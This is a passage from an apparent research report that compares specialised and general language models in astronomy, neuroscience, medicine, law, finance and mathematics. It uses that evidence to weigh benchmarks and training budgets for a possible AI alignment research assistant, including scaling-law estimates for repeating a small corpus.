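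The instructions required questions that made sense without the article. They also required four options of similar length, because the model had tended to make the correct one the longest. The model also had to give an explanation and the supporting paragraphs for every question. A group that copies this method therefore gets the passages to supply in its three-way test with almost no extra work.

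Experts checked only some of the questions. Ting and colleagues admit that some questions are vague and that some answers from the older reviews, which go back to 1963, may be out of date. In *AstroMLab 4*, de Haan, Ting and colleagues (2025) later used another model to remove questions that depended on one paper's details, leaving 3,846.

The human score comes from only two astronomers, both from the team. *AstroMLab 3* (2024) reports that each answered about 100 questions, at around 30 seconds a question and without looking anything up. Both scored about 68%, where guessing would give 25%. The score shows how widely the questions range, since no astronomer works in every subfield, but it is a poor guide to how well an astronomer would do with more time and access to the literature. AstroMLab-1 measures the first of the assistant's three jobs, recalling the literature. The best general models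 of late 2025 scored around 89% to 90% on it, which leaves little room to show an improvement.

BrainBench measures the second job, prediction. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built it from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists rewrote the results in 200 of them, for instance by swapping the roles of two brain regions, and left the background and methods alone. Each altered abstract had to be factually wrong but still coherent, so if they changed "increases" to "decreases" in one sentence, every later sentence had to agree. The person or model taking the test sees both versions and picks the real one.

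Luo and colleagues recruited 202 neuroscientists and excluded 31 who failed simple attention checks, never rated their confidence or expertise, or admitted cheating. The other 171 had an average of ten years' experience. Each judged nine pairs, three of them from a further set of 100 that GPT-4 had written. Their average accuracy was 63.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was only 66.2% even among the answers where people rated their own expertise highest.

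Every general model in the study beat the experts at choosing between a real result and an edited one, but this is easier than predicting what an experiment will show. A model may also pick up on small traces of the editing. However, Luo and colleagues found that the models performed much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, which suggests that they were also using the background and methods.

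The same method would work well with alignment abstracts, and a few researchers could probably produce 200 pairs in a reasonable time. They would need to use papers from after the model's training cutoff and check for earlier forum posts announcing the same results.

### What exists for alignment

No published test of alignment knowledge is adequate for this decision. There seems to be nothing like AstroMLab-1 for testing recall of the alignment literature. There have been several recent attempts to test research judgement, all of them narrow.

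The most relevant test is *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), which measures how often a model agrees with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety proposals is better. The researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and Baig and colleagues then kept only the judgements held with strong confidence. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that people agree 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60%. With so few pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so the model was worse than the researchers but only modestly better than chance. The filtering also removed many of the cases on which researchers disagree, which are common in alignment. A high score would show that a model shares the researchers' preferences, but not that the projects they prefer would succeed.

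Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combine three tests of reasoning about questions that experiments can't settle, such as those in philosophy and in forecasting the effects of AI. This kind of reasoning is a large part of alignment research. But how well a model judges arguments might not reflect how well it knows the field's literature, so the index can't replace a test of recall. *TastyBench* measures research taste through citations, which its creators suspect are a flawed proxy.

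Anthropic has tested automated researchers on reducing known failures such as deception, partly because public benchmarks can score the results. Its post on this work gives scalable oversight (supervising models on work that people cannot easily check) as an example of a task that is hard to score. A group that wants an assistant for such tasks would have to rely on experts to assess its output.

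### How such tests mislead

In astronomy, a group that tested general models only on recall would have greatly overestimated their research ability. General models can answer nearly nine in ten AstroMLab-1 questions correctly. Most scores on that test did not improve when de Haan and colleagues turned on the models' step-by-step reasoning modes, probably because the questions mainly test recall. But the five general models that Fan and colleagues tested in 2026 got only 59% to 65% of the hard Astro2Method questions right when asked directly.

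Prompting also affects the comparison. Ting and colleagues used each model's default settings and tuned no prompts, which is the fairest simple policy. A group that spends a month refining prompts for its own specialist but writes one hasty prompt for the general model will credit the training with gains that came from the prompting. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, a system built for the task reached 63.6% on one test, and the paper attributes the general models' chance-level scores to a need for better elicitation.

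Practice with a test's format can also raise a model's score without adding to its knowledge. *AstroMLab 3* improved its specialist's score by blending in some of Meta's general chat model. It then trained another copy of the specialist on multiple-choice questions in the same output format but unrelated to the new knowledge being tested. That copy did almost as well without the blending, so the improvement had come from learning how to answer such questions.

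Luo and colleagues scored BrainBench by comparing the perplexity of the two abstracts and counting the one with lower perplexity as the model's choice, rather than asking the model to choose. This can't be done with a commercial model whose developer does not reveal token probabilities, and a score from written answers is not comparable with one from perplexity.

Leaked questions are the most familiar problem. *AstroMLab 2* (2024) describes a plan to publish the AstroMLab-1 questions but withhold the answer key. This helps, but a general model may still have read the review articles behind the questions. Luo and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation in several ways, including whether the models did better on abstracts from earlier in the year, and found none. In the comments on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a reader proposes testing for memorisation more directly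 by giving the model only a paper's title and authors and asking it to recall as much as it can. Giving the same task to a model whose training ended before the paper appeared would show how much can be guessed.

Search can also leak answers. Fan and colleagues found that agents required to search the web scored 6 to 8 points higher than agents that weren't. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the whole net gain of 41 questions came from cases where it found the paper the question was based on. That would be a success in a test of recall, but it amounts to looking up the answer when the test is meant to measure prediction, so the group should limit the search to documents older than the experiment.

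Even a private test becomes less reliable if the group keeps adjusting its assistant to raise the score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a sensible defence. The automated researcher tries to raise scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure, while a separate benchmark, which it never sees, shows whether the improvement carries over. Further tests check that the model's general abilities have not declined. A small group can do something similar by setting aside a quarter of its questions, preferably from different sources, and using them only once, to compare the finished assistant with its base model.

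## Comparing specialised models with general ones in other fields

Researchers in several larger fields have already trained specialised models, as the alignment group is considering doing. Judging their results requires two comparisons. Comparing a specialised model with its base model shows what the extra training added, and comparing it with the best general model available at the time shows whether a researcher has any reason to use it. Many specialised models have beaten their base model but not the best general model, and a few were already behind the best general model when they were published.

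### Medicine

Medicine has many specialised models and the most careful test of them. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) compared ten medical models with the general models they were built from, which were versions of Llama and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Some makers had continued pretraining on research articles from PubMed, a public database of biomedical literature. Others had trained mostly on exam questions and conversations, or had not disclosed their training data.

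Some of the test questions were about clinical notes, the records that doctors write about patients. For example, a model might have to work out what an abbreviation in a note meant. With three worked examples in the input, the medical models did significantly better than their base models in 8 of 30 comparisons (26.7%), tied in 5 (16.7%) and did significantly worse in 17 (56.7%). There were only 30 comparisons because the notes in most of the datasets were too long to leave room for examples. On exam-style questions about medical knowledge, the medical models won 12.4% of comparisons, tied 49.4% and lost 38.2%.

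Some of the losses had little to do with medicine, because Jeong and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model rambled or repeated all the options. When they forced the models to pick one answer letter, losses on medical knowledge fell from 38.2% to 14.6%, and most of the comparisons became ties. Losses on clinical notes fell only to 43.3%. The medical training did less damage than it first appeared, but it still brought little benefit.

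The makers of these models had reported clear improvements, but some had never tested the base model, and none had checked whether the gains could be due to chance. Researchers also commonly give both models the same prompt, which can favour one of them. Jeong and colleagues measured the effect of these habits on the medical-knowledge questions, without worked examples. The medical models won 9.0% of comparisons when each model had its own best prompt and small differences counted as ties. The same medical models won 74.2% when both models had the prompt that suited the medical one and any difference counted as a win.

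The best prompt for a specialised model could differ only slightly from the best one for its base model. On one test, the best layout for Clinical-Camel, a medical version of Llama 2 70B, put the word "Question" between asterisks, while the best one for Llama 2 70B put hash marks before it. With three examples in the input, Clinical-Camel beat its base model in 54.5% of comparisons on medical knowledge when both used Clinical-Camel's best prompt, but in none when each used its own.

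The medical training did have a small benefit. When Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned both models in each pair on practice questions for the test, the medical models were ahead on medical knowledge by 1.6% on average and were never significantly worse. On clinical notes, 90.7% of the comparisons were ties.

The models built on Llama 3 tended to gain less from medical training than those built on the older Llama 2. In a smaller comparison of seven models, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, found that only BioMistral consistently beat its base model, and both did fairly poorly on the tests. Meanwhile, general models were improving quickly. By 2024, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and no special medical training ranked above a 70-billion-parameter medical model on a public leaderboard.

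Further training on medical text has worked better in German. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) describes 7-billion-parameter models trained further on German medical text from the web. In head-to-head comparisons with a general 24-billion-parameter model, one of them won about 3.5 times as often as it had before the extra training. If it rarely won before, it could still lose most of the time. The training also made the models wordier and more likely to mix languages.

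### Astronomy

Astronomy can help show what makes a specialised model work, because early attempts in the field failed and later ones succeeded. The original AstroLLaMA was Llama 2 7B with further training on the abstracts of 326,238 papers. At roughly 300 tokens per abstract, it was trained on about 100 million tokens of astronomy text, which is between the low and middle estimates for the alignment literature. According to *AstroMLab 2*, AstroLLaMA answered 43.5% of the AstroMLab-1 questions correctly, compared with 51.3% for its base model. A second version, also trained on introductions and conclusions, scored 44.3%.

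The researchers then tried the longer extracts on stronger base models. Llama 3 8B scored 72.0% before the training and 71.9% after it. Llama 2 70B improved from 73.9% to 76.0%, but lost the gain when they fine-tuned it into an assistant on about 30,000 conversations, a third of them about astronomy. Asked questions in the ordinary way, this assistant scored 64.7%, compared with 70.7% for Meta's own assistant version of Llama 2 70B. Yet the AstroLLaMA assistant scored 75.4% when the researchers took its answers from the probabilities it gave to each option, so it still had the knowledge but had become worse at answering questions.

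An overlapping team trained the next model, AstroSage, on far more data. In *Achieving GPT-4o Level Performance in Astronomy*, the third AstroMLab paper, de Haan, Ting and colleagues (2024) continued the pretraining of Llama 3.1 8B on about 250,000 preprints, nearly 30,000 Wikipedia articles and some 800 textbooks. They give the total as 3.3 billion tokens, although the 19.9 gigabytes of plain text would be about 5 billion at the usual four bytes per token. They left out the review articles that the test questions came from.

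They then had a language model write more than 11 million questions and answers from the papers, and kept the 8.8 million that a grading model gave full marks. These made up the largest part of a fine-tuning dataset of 2.0 billion tokens. They trained the model on this dataset six times, for a total of about 12 billion tokens, compared with only 6.6 billion tokens of raw text. Finally, they merged the model with Meta's assistant version of Llama by averaging the two models' parameters, which restored much of the general ability it had lost.

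This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on the cleaned version of AstroMLab-1 from 75.7% to 81.9%. De Haan and colleagues later used much the same procedure on Llama 3.1 70B, whose score rose from 82.5% to 89.0%. Continued pretraining of the larger model took 168,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour), and fine-tuning took another 43,000. Astronomy questions again made up a large share of the fine-tuning data (about 30% according to the paper's text, 22% according to its chart), so the raw text may account for only part of the 6.5-point gain.

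The fine-tuning data for the smaller AstroSage included questions about each paper's title, date, first author and preprint number, so that users could refer to papers in conversation. The model still could not reliably name a paper's first author when given its preprint number. An alignment group that wants accurate citations is likely to have the same problem, and probably needs search to solve it.

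AstroSage 70B, finished in May 2025, scored 89.0%, slightly above the 88.2% that DeepSeek R1, a general model released that January that anyone can download, scored on the same test. The test has 3,846 questions, so each score has a standard error of about half a point. By the end of 2025, Claude 4.5 Opus had matched AstroSage 70B, GPT-5.2 had reached 89.4% and Gemini 3.0 Flash 90.3%. The smaller AstroSage was level with GPT-4o on the original questions (80.9% to 80.4%), but on the cleaned set GPT-4o scored 85.1%, more than 3 points above the smaller AstroSage.

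Lama, Das and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap in a newer test, reported in *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*. They collected problems from the American astronomy olympiad that require a worked answer. GPT-5 graded the answers, giving half marks for partly correct ones. Several of AstroSage's makers took part in the study.

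| Model | Marks out of 204 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 144.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 139 |
| gpt-oss-120b (open general model from OpenAI) | 133.5 |
| AstroSage 70B | 68 |
| gpt-oss-20b (a smaller version) | 67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, assistant version | 53 |
| Llama 3 8B, assistant version | 24.5 |
| AstroSage 8B | 20.5 |

AstroSage 70B still beats the model it came from, but GPT-5.5 earned more than twice as many marks as AstroSage 70B. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also graded the answers, scored gpt-oss-20b well above AstroSage 70B. The olympiad problems are public, so any of the models may have been trained on some of them.

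Lama and colleagues caution that this comparison did not isolate the effect of specialisation, because the strongest general models had not received the same astronomy training. The June 2026 survey *Reasoning4Sciences* found no other reasoning model specialised in astronomy. A specialist built on a 2026 base model might well beat that base model. But its makers would have to repeat the work for each new generation, and the choice of base model now affects the score far more than the astronomy training does.

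### Neuroscience

BrainBench, which tests whether a model can tell a real abstract from an altered one, allows a similar comparison for predicting results. Luo and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience articles from 100 journals. To save compute, they used LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a smaller set of added ones. The resulting model, BrainGPT, scored 3 percentage points higher than the original, or about six more correct answers out of 200.

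The training made the real abstracts much more predictable to the model, so it clearly worked as measured by test loss, the usual metric. It had a far smaller effect on how well the model chose between real and altered abstracts, probably because it made the altered versions more predictable too. An alignment group could easily find that training greatly improves loss on forum posts but barely improves the quality of the model's answers.

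In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) tested how much GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, a tiny model by present standards, could learn from neuroscience text. They trained OpenAI's pretrained version on the same 1.3 billion tokens, and it scored 63.5% on BrainBench, level with the human experts. Training the model from scratch on neuroscience text alone worked less well at first, but the score rose to 63% when they also built a new tokenizer from that text, which split fewer technical terms into pieces.

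These small models were still about 15 points behind large general models. Versions of GPT-2 with up to 774 million parameters, trained only on neuroscience, narrowed the gap and scored higher than the experts. They also did better than TinyLlama, a general model with 1.1 billion parameters. For very small models, text from the field can partly make up for their size. But Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B did much better than these GPT-2 models without any extra training in neuroscience, and a research group could download either one for free.

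### Law, accounting and finance

*The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether larger models gain less from domain text. The team started with 58 billion tokens of Portuguese web pages and selected 8.4 billion each for law, medicine and accounting. They trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, for either seven passes over one of these selections or one pass over the whole collection, so each model had the same amount of training.

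Specialised models did better on Brazilian professional exams than models trained on everything, at every size tested. The researchers had expected large models to benefit less from selecting specialised training text, because they would have room for both general and specialised knowledge. On law, the advantage in efficiency grew with size, and the 14-billion-parameter specialist reached its best result with 4.3 times less computing than the model trained on everything. The specialists also forgot less of their earlier knowledge, because they needed fewer training steps to reach their best results.

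This is good evidence that a group paying for continued pretraining should choose relevant text. It does not show that the training is worth paying for, because the study compared it with training on more general Portuguese text, not with a newer general model. Malaquias Junior and colleagues scored the exams by the probability each model gave to the correct letter, which can improve without changing many answers. They also chose Portuguese because open training datasets contain little of it, so they expected a large effect. They filtered the legal text more strictly than the accounting text. On a relevance scale from 0 to 5, they kept legal pages that scored above 3 but had to accept accounting pages that scored as low as 1 to collect enough.

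English legal text has also helped. According to the same paper's summary of earlier work, SaulLM-7B, which is Mistral 7B trained further on 30 billion legal tokens, beat its base model on legal tests. Its makers then trained much larger models on 540 billion legal tokens. Most results improved, but performance on some tasks got worse as the models grew.

The best-known case of a specialist model falling behind at once comes from finance. In *BloombergGPT*, Wu, Irsoy and colleagues (2023) trained a 50-billion-parameter model from scratch on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text. Because it had no base model to compare it with, they compared it with general models. It averaged about 62.5 on five public financial tasks, compared with about 54 for BLOOM, a general model more than three times its size.

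GPT-4 came out two weeks before the BloombergGPT paper. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) later compared the two models in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 answered 76% correctly and BloombergGPT 43%. GPT-4 was also better at judging the sentiment of financial news. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people, places and companies in financial documents, a narrow task with strict rules about what counts as a name.

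### Mathematics

The largest gains from domain text have come in mathematics. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) created Minerva by continuing to pretrain Google's general model PaLM on 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and scientific papers. On MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students, the largest version's score rose from 8.8% to 33.6%, and the smallest version's from 1.5% to 14.1%.

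Others repeated this success with open models. In *Llemma*, Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) raised Code Llama 34B's score on the same test from 12.2% to 25.0% by training it on 55 billion tokens of papers, web pages and mathematical code. Code Llama was already a specialist, made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens of code. Its 7-billion-parameter version matched the general Llama 2 70B at programming.

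The most instructive case for alignment is *DeepSeekMath* (2024), by Shao, Wang and colleagues. They trained a classifier to find mathematical pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and collected 120 billion tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters trained largely on these pages scored 36.2% on the MATH benchmark, better than the largest Minerva model, which has 77 times as many parameters. They also tried training on arXiv papers alone, which brought no notable improvement on any of their mathematical tests.

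This is probably because web pages about mathematics contain many worked problems close to the test's level, while research papers mostly present finished results to other specialists. Shao and colleagues did not rule out that papers would help larger models or other tasks. Even so, the alignment literature looks more like the arXiv papers than the web pages, with long arguments and reports of experiments but few short problems followed by solutions.

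General models soon overtook these specialists as well. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck et al., 2023) reported that GPT-4 scored 42.5% on MATH. Developers of general models also began pretraining on large amounts of mathematical text. When a type of text is this useful and freely available on the web, a specialist's developers can't expect to be the only ones using it for long.

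### How long the gains lasted

The table compares these cases. "Overtaken" means that a general model available to researchers did better on the same kind of test.

| Field and model | Domain tokens | Base model | Gain over the base model | Overtaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, ten models | Varies | Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral 7B | No consistent gain; 1.6% on medical knowledge after fine-tuning | By 2024, for the older ones |
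| Astronomy, AstroLLaMA 7B | About 100 million | Llama 2 7B | Loss of 7.8 points | Never ahead |
| Astronomy, AstroSage 8B | 3.3 billion, plus questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2 points | Before release, by larger models |
| Astronomy, AstroSage 70B | At least 3.3 billion, plus questions | Llama 3.1 70B | 6.5 points | Late 2025, after about seven months |
| Neuroscience, small GPT-2 | 1.3 billion | GPT-2 | Reached the level of experts | Before release |
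| Neuroscience, BrainGPT | 1.3 billion | Mistral 7B | 3 points | Unclear |
| Law, in Portuguese | 8.4 billion | Qwen2.5 | Better than equal training on general text | Unclear |
| Finance, BloombergGPT | 363 billion | None | About 8 points above BLOOM | Before release |
| Mathematics, Minerva | 38.5 billion | PaLM | 24.8 points | March 2023, after nine months |
| Mathematics, Llemma 34B | 55 billion | Code Llama 34B | 12.8 points | Before release |

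The dates when general models overtook specialists slightly favour the general models, which were often much larger or more expensive to run. A specialist can remain the best model of its size even after a larger general model overtakes it. AstroSage 8B was the best model with about 8 billion parameters when it appeared.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The clearest gains from specialised training went to models that had been bad at the task. PaLM, for example, could solve fewer than one in ten of the MATH problems beforehand. Medical models built on Llama 2 tended to gain more than those built on Llama 3. In astronomy, Llama 3 70B scored 10 points higher than Llama 2 70B, about five times what AstroLLaMA 70B gained from training on astronomy papers. Testing what a general model lacks is therefore the best available way to estimate how much training could add.

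Domain text also helped more when the base model had probably seen little like it. This pattern fits the German and Portuguese results, as well as the disappointing results with English-language PubMed articles, which general models may well have been trained on already. The alignment literature is also mostly public and in English. Its main advantage over PubMed as training text is that much of it is recent, so a model with an old training cutoff would not have been trained on it.

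Text quality also mattered. The first AstroLLaMA models were trained on text whose formatting the researchers later judged to be poorly cleaned. When they replaced it with machine-written summaries of whole papers, the 8-billion-parameter assistant's score rose from 61.8% to 69.0%, though it remained below that of Meta's own version. For AstroSage, de Haan and colleagues removed the 2% of text that a language model predicted least accurately, much of it garbled equations and tables. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), a study of clinical models, cites earlier work in which extra pretraining made a model worse at predicting text from the target field itself. It also cites a medical project that matched the results of a full fine-tuning dataset with a well-chosen 1% of it.

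Fine-tuning could decide whether the training on domain text was useful. AstroLLaMA 70B learned some astronomy, but lost the benefit when fine-tuning on 30,000 conversations taught it to answer badly. AstroSage was fine-tuned on millions of questions about the field, then merged with a good general assistant. A small group might gather and clean the papers well and still end up with an assistant that its researchers like less than the original model.

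The evidence on model size is mixed. With the longer extracts, AstroLLaMA lost 7 points at 7 billion parameters, stayed level at 8 billion and gained 2.1 points at 70 billion, but the base models also came from different generations. AstroSage gained about the same at 8 and 70 billion. In the Portuguese experiments, larger models used legal text more efficiently. These results give no reason to think that large models are worse candidates for specialisation, and very small ones seem more likely to lose what they learned earlier.

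The amount of text is the hardest factor for the alignment field to change. Where the size of the corpus is known, almost every gain came from more than the estimated 250 million tokens of alignment text, usually many times more. BrainGPT gained 3 points with five times as much text, AstroSage gained 6 with at least 13 times as much, and Minerva gained 25 with about 150 times as much. The original AstroLLaMA, whose corpus was closest in size to alignment's, lost performance. Its training was crude and its base model weak, so better methods would probably avoid the loss, but no case here shows a large gain from a corpus that small.

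### When a specialist is still worth having

Specialised models can cost less to run, an advantage that a ranking by accuracy leaves out. De Haan and colleagues estimate that AstroSage 70B costs 35 to 75 times less to run than the leading commercial models with similar scores on astronomy questions. Processing the entire astronomy section of arXiv, about 3 billion tokens, would cost roughly $1,000 with AstroSage and $10,000 with Gemini 3.0 Flash. This saving matters to someone who wants to extract data from every paper in a large field and repeat the job whenever the questions change.

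However, the savings have to cover the cost of training. AstroSage 70B took 211,000 GPU-hours in all, which would cost about $420,000 at an assumed two dollars per hour, although the team used a government supercomputer. If each pass over the archive saved $9,000, astronomers would need 47 passes to cover that cost. The alignment literature is about a twelfth the size of the astronomy archive, so a single pass would cost only about $800 even with Gemini 3.0 Flash. A small field has less text to process and fewer users to share the expense of training. Agents that work on experiments all day use far more tokens, but they also depend more on general reasoning, where the specialised astronomy models did badly.

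Privacy is a stronger argument in some fields. A hospital may not be able to send patient records to an outside company, and a space agency may have data it has not yet released. Both can run a downloaded model on their own machines. Open models also let researchers repeat an experiment years later with exactly the same model, inspect its token probabilities as BrainBench requires, and control its training data. That control made the small GPT-2 models useful to Luo and colleagues, who could be sure that the training text contained none of the test abstracts.

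Most of these advantages belong to any open model, specialised or not. The value scores that de Haan and colleagues publish imply that gpt-oss-120b costs about 40% less to run than AstroSage 70B. The general model scored 3.3 points lower on recalling astronomy but earned nearly twice as many marks on the olympiad problems. An astronomer who mainly needs recall could reasonably prefer AstroSage, but the general model would be better for help with calculations.

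Most alignment literature is public, so privacy matters mainly to organisations with unpublished research. An AI company might not want to send internal results to a competitor's model, and it may have enough private text and experiment logs to make training its own model worthwhile. A small independent group could keep its drafts private by running an open general model on rented or borrowed machines, without training one.

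## Training on a small corpus: amount, repetition and mixing

Most of the specialised models that clearly beat their base models were trained on more than a billion tokens of domain text. The alignment group has perhaps a tenth of that, so if it trains a model at all, it will have to repeat the same documents many times. It needs to decide how many times to repeat them and how much general text to mix in.

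### Repeating a small corpus on its own

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2025, first released in 2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models to measure the effect of repeating training text. They trained one model with 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion tokens of fresh web text, and another of the same size on four passes over 44 billion tokens. The second model's final test loss was only 0.5% higher. Smaller models also scored about the same on 19 language tasks with up to four passes over the text. After that, each extra pass helped less, and for a model with 4.2 billion parameters the benefit had disappeared by about 40 passes.

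Repeated text is nearly as good as new text for up to four passes. People often quote four passes as a limit, but a group that has no new text may gain from more. Models with 146 million parameters reached their lowest loss after 59 passes over a corpus of 100 million tokens, which is not far from the size of the core alignment literature.

That loss was still poor, at 3.72 (a perplexity of about 41). Models trained on 25 billion unique tokens of the same kind of text reached about 2.36 (a perplexity of about 11). Repetition can't make up for such a small corpus when the model has to learn English, mathematics and programming from it too, so the group should start from a general model.

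### Mixing in text that doesn't run out

Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, describe more than 2,000 training runs at Apple in which only part of the text was scarce. They limited German, for example, to between 50 million and 1 billion tokens, and mixed it with English web pages that never ran out. They ran similar experiments with French, Swahili, mathematical web pages, scientific papers and Wikipedia. In each run, the number of passes over the scarce text follows from a simple formula:

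r = h × D_total / D_target

D_target is the number of unique domain tokens, D_total is the number of tokens in the whole training run, and h is the share of those tokens that comes from the domain corpus. The result, r, is the number of training passes over that corpus.

The best r, the one with the lowest loss on held-out domain text, rose as the training runs got longer and reached 15 to 20. Sedova and colleagues think the general text helps by discouraging memorisation. Most of the text in each training step is new to the model, so a change to the parameters that only helps it recite the German pages will not help it predict the English ones.

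DatologyAI's experiments on specialised pretraining with a one-billion-parameter model point to a similar range. When 10% of the training text came from a 300-million-token music corpus, the loss on held-out music began to rise after 50 to 70 billion training tokens, or 17 to 23 passes through the corpus. But a 5% share was still among the best choices after 33 passes. This fits poorly with the Apple finding that the damage starts at about the same number of passes whatever the share, so 15 to 20 passes is better treated as a starting point than a rule.

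The value of r doesn't have to be exact. When Sedova and colleagues mixed Wikipedia and scientific papers into web text, a wide range of values for r did at least as well as the best possible run that used 10% less compute.

### A training budget for alignment

Suppose the group has 90 million unique tokens, a little above the low estimate for core technical work, and sets h at 5%. Fifteen passes then require 15 × 90 million / 0.05 = 27 billion training tokens, and twenty passes require 36 billion. Only 1.35 to 1.8 billion of those tokens would be alignment text, and the rest would be general web text, which anyone can download in large quantities.

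A smaller share means a longer run for the same number of passes. At 1%, the group would need 135 to 180 billion tokens, and at 10% it would need 13.5 to 18 billion.

To estimate what the repeated text is worth, Sedova and colleagues adapted a formula from Muennighoff and colleagues:

D_T = D_target × (1 + r1 × (1 − e^(−(r−1)/r1)))

D_T is the effective amount of domain text, meaning the number of fresh tokens that would be as useful as the repeated ones. The constant e is about 2.718, and r1 controls how quickly repetition becomes less useful. With a single pass, r is 1 and D_T equals D_target. With many passes, D_T levels off near (1 + r1) × D_target.

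Sedova and colleagues estimated r1 from their runs but did not report its value. The table below uses 15, the value Muennighoff and colleagues found for a corpus repeated on its own. The right value for a mixture may be higher.

| Passes (r) | Training tokens at h = 5% | Alignment tokens shown | Effective alignment tokens (D_T) | Average value compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 billion | 90 million | 90 million | 100% |
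| 4 | 7.2 billion | 360 million | 335 million | 93% |
| 10 | 18 billion | 900 million | 699 million | 78% |
| 15 | 27 billion | 1.35 billion | 909 million | 67% |
| 20 | 36 billion | 1.8 billion | 1.06 billion | 59% |
| 40 | 72 billion | 3.6 billion | 1.34 billion | 37% |

Going from 15 passes to 20 shows the model another 450 million alignment tokens, which are worth only about 150 million fresh ones. However long the group trains, repeating the corpus can't make it worth more than 1.44 billion fresh tokens in total.

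The same formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit of collecting more text. If the group doubled its corpus by adding another 90 million tokens and kept to 27 billion training tokens, the model would train on the larger corpus 7.5 times. The effective amount of text, D_T, would rise by only 24%, from 909 million to 1.13 billion tokens. That probably understates the benefit, because the new papers would report results that the old ones don't contain. The formula measures a token's value only by how much it lowers the average loss, so it leaves out which facts the model could learn from it.

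The full formula for predicting loss also has to count the general text:

D_eff = (1 − h) × D_total + τ × D_T

τ (tau) is the value of one effective domain token relative to one general token. It has to be estimated from training runs in the field itself, and nobody seems to have done this for alignment. The group can therefore use the table to compare numbers of passes, but not to predict how far its loss would fall.

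The computing would be cheap for this kind of work. In *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models*, Ponnock (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 400 million tokens in just under ten hours, using one Nvidia H100. At that speed, 27 to 36 billion tokens would take about 670 to 890 GPU-hours, or roughly $1,300 to $1,800 at two dollars an hour. An 8-billion-parameter model might cost two or three times as much. Paying engineers to clean the corpus and turn the result into a usable assistant would cost far more.

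### Where the extrapolation is unsafe

All of Apple's models had fewer than one billion parameters, while a useful research assistant would probably have at least 8 billion. Sedova and colleagues found that larger models overfit faster and, for the same length of training, did best with fewer passes, so 15 to 20 passes may be too many for a large model. Larger models still reached a lower loss than smaller ones on the same scarce text, so their faster overfitting is not a reason to choose a small model.

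They also tested how well their formula extends to a larger model by fitting it to German runs with up to 340 million parameters, then using it to choose the mixture for a model with 539 million. The best mixture would typically have reached the same loss as the recommended one with 58% fewer training tokens. In a similar test on mathematics, the figure was 24%. Because the formula was this inaccurate for a model about 60% larger, it is a weak guide for a model ten times larger than any it was fitted to.

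Some evidence points the other way. In *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula to models with fewer than one billion parameters and used it to predict the best mixture for an 8-billion-parameter model. However, their formula assumes that no source of text runs out, which is the main difficulty with a small corpus.

The effective-data formula has another weakness. It allows repeated text to become worthless but never harmful, even though test loss does rise when a model overfits. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count every repeated token as if it were fresh and then add a penalty to the loss. The simplest version of the penalty is:

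penalty = P × (r − 1) × N / D_target

N is the number of parameters, and P is a constant that measures how readily models overfit under given training settings. The penalty grows with every pass, and grows faster when the model is large relative to its corpus. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 90 million unique tokens has 89 parameters per token, while the runs behind this formula had at most 20. Those runs also repeated a single corpus, and mixing in fresh text should reduce the penalty. For both reasons, the formula can't supply a number for alignment either.

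Muennighoff and colleagues considered accounting for harm from repetition in their formula but decided against it, partly because anyone can stop training when the loss stops falling. That is a reasonable answer for someone monitoring a training run, but less so for someone planning one. Lovelace and colleagues took 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computing, and trained the model that each formula recommended. The older formula's model had 950 million parameters and reached a perplexity of 19.34 after seven passes. The new formula's model had 2.2 billion parameters and reached a lower perplexity of 17.73 after three passes.

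They also found that stronger weight decay reduces the harm. This setting shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step, which makes memorising harder. Raising it from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%, although it made results slightly worse when the model saw each token only once. Apple used a weight decay of only 0.01 and did not tune it, so a group that used more might be able to repeat its corpus more often than the Apple results suggest.

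Finally, Apple's models and those of Lovelace and colleagues were trained from scratch. The alignment group would continue training a general model that has probably already been trained on many of the same papers and posts, some of them more than once. The true number of passes over that text would therefore be higher than r, by an amount that nobody outside the company that trained the model can check.

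### Whether to add the text early or late

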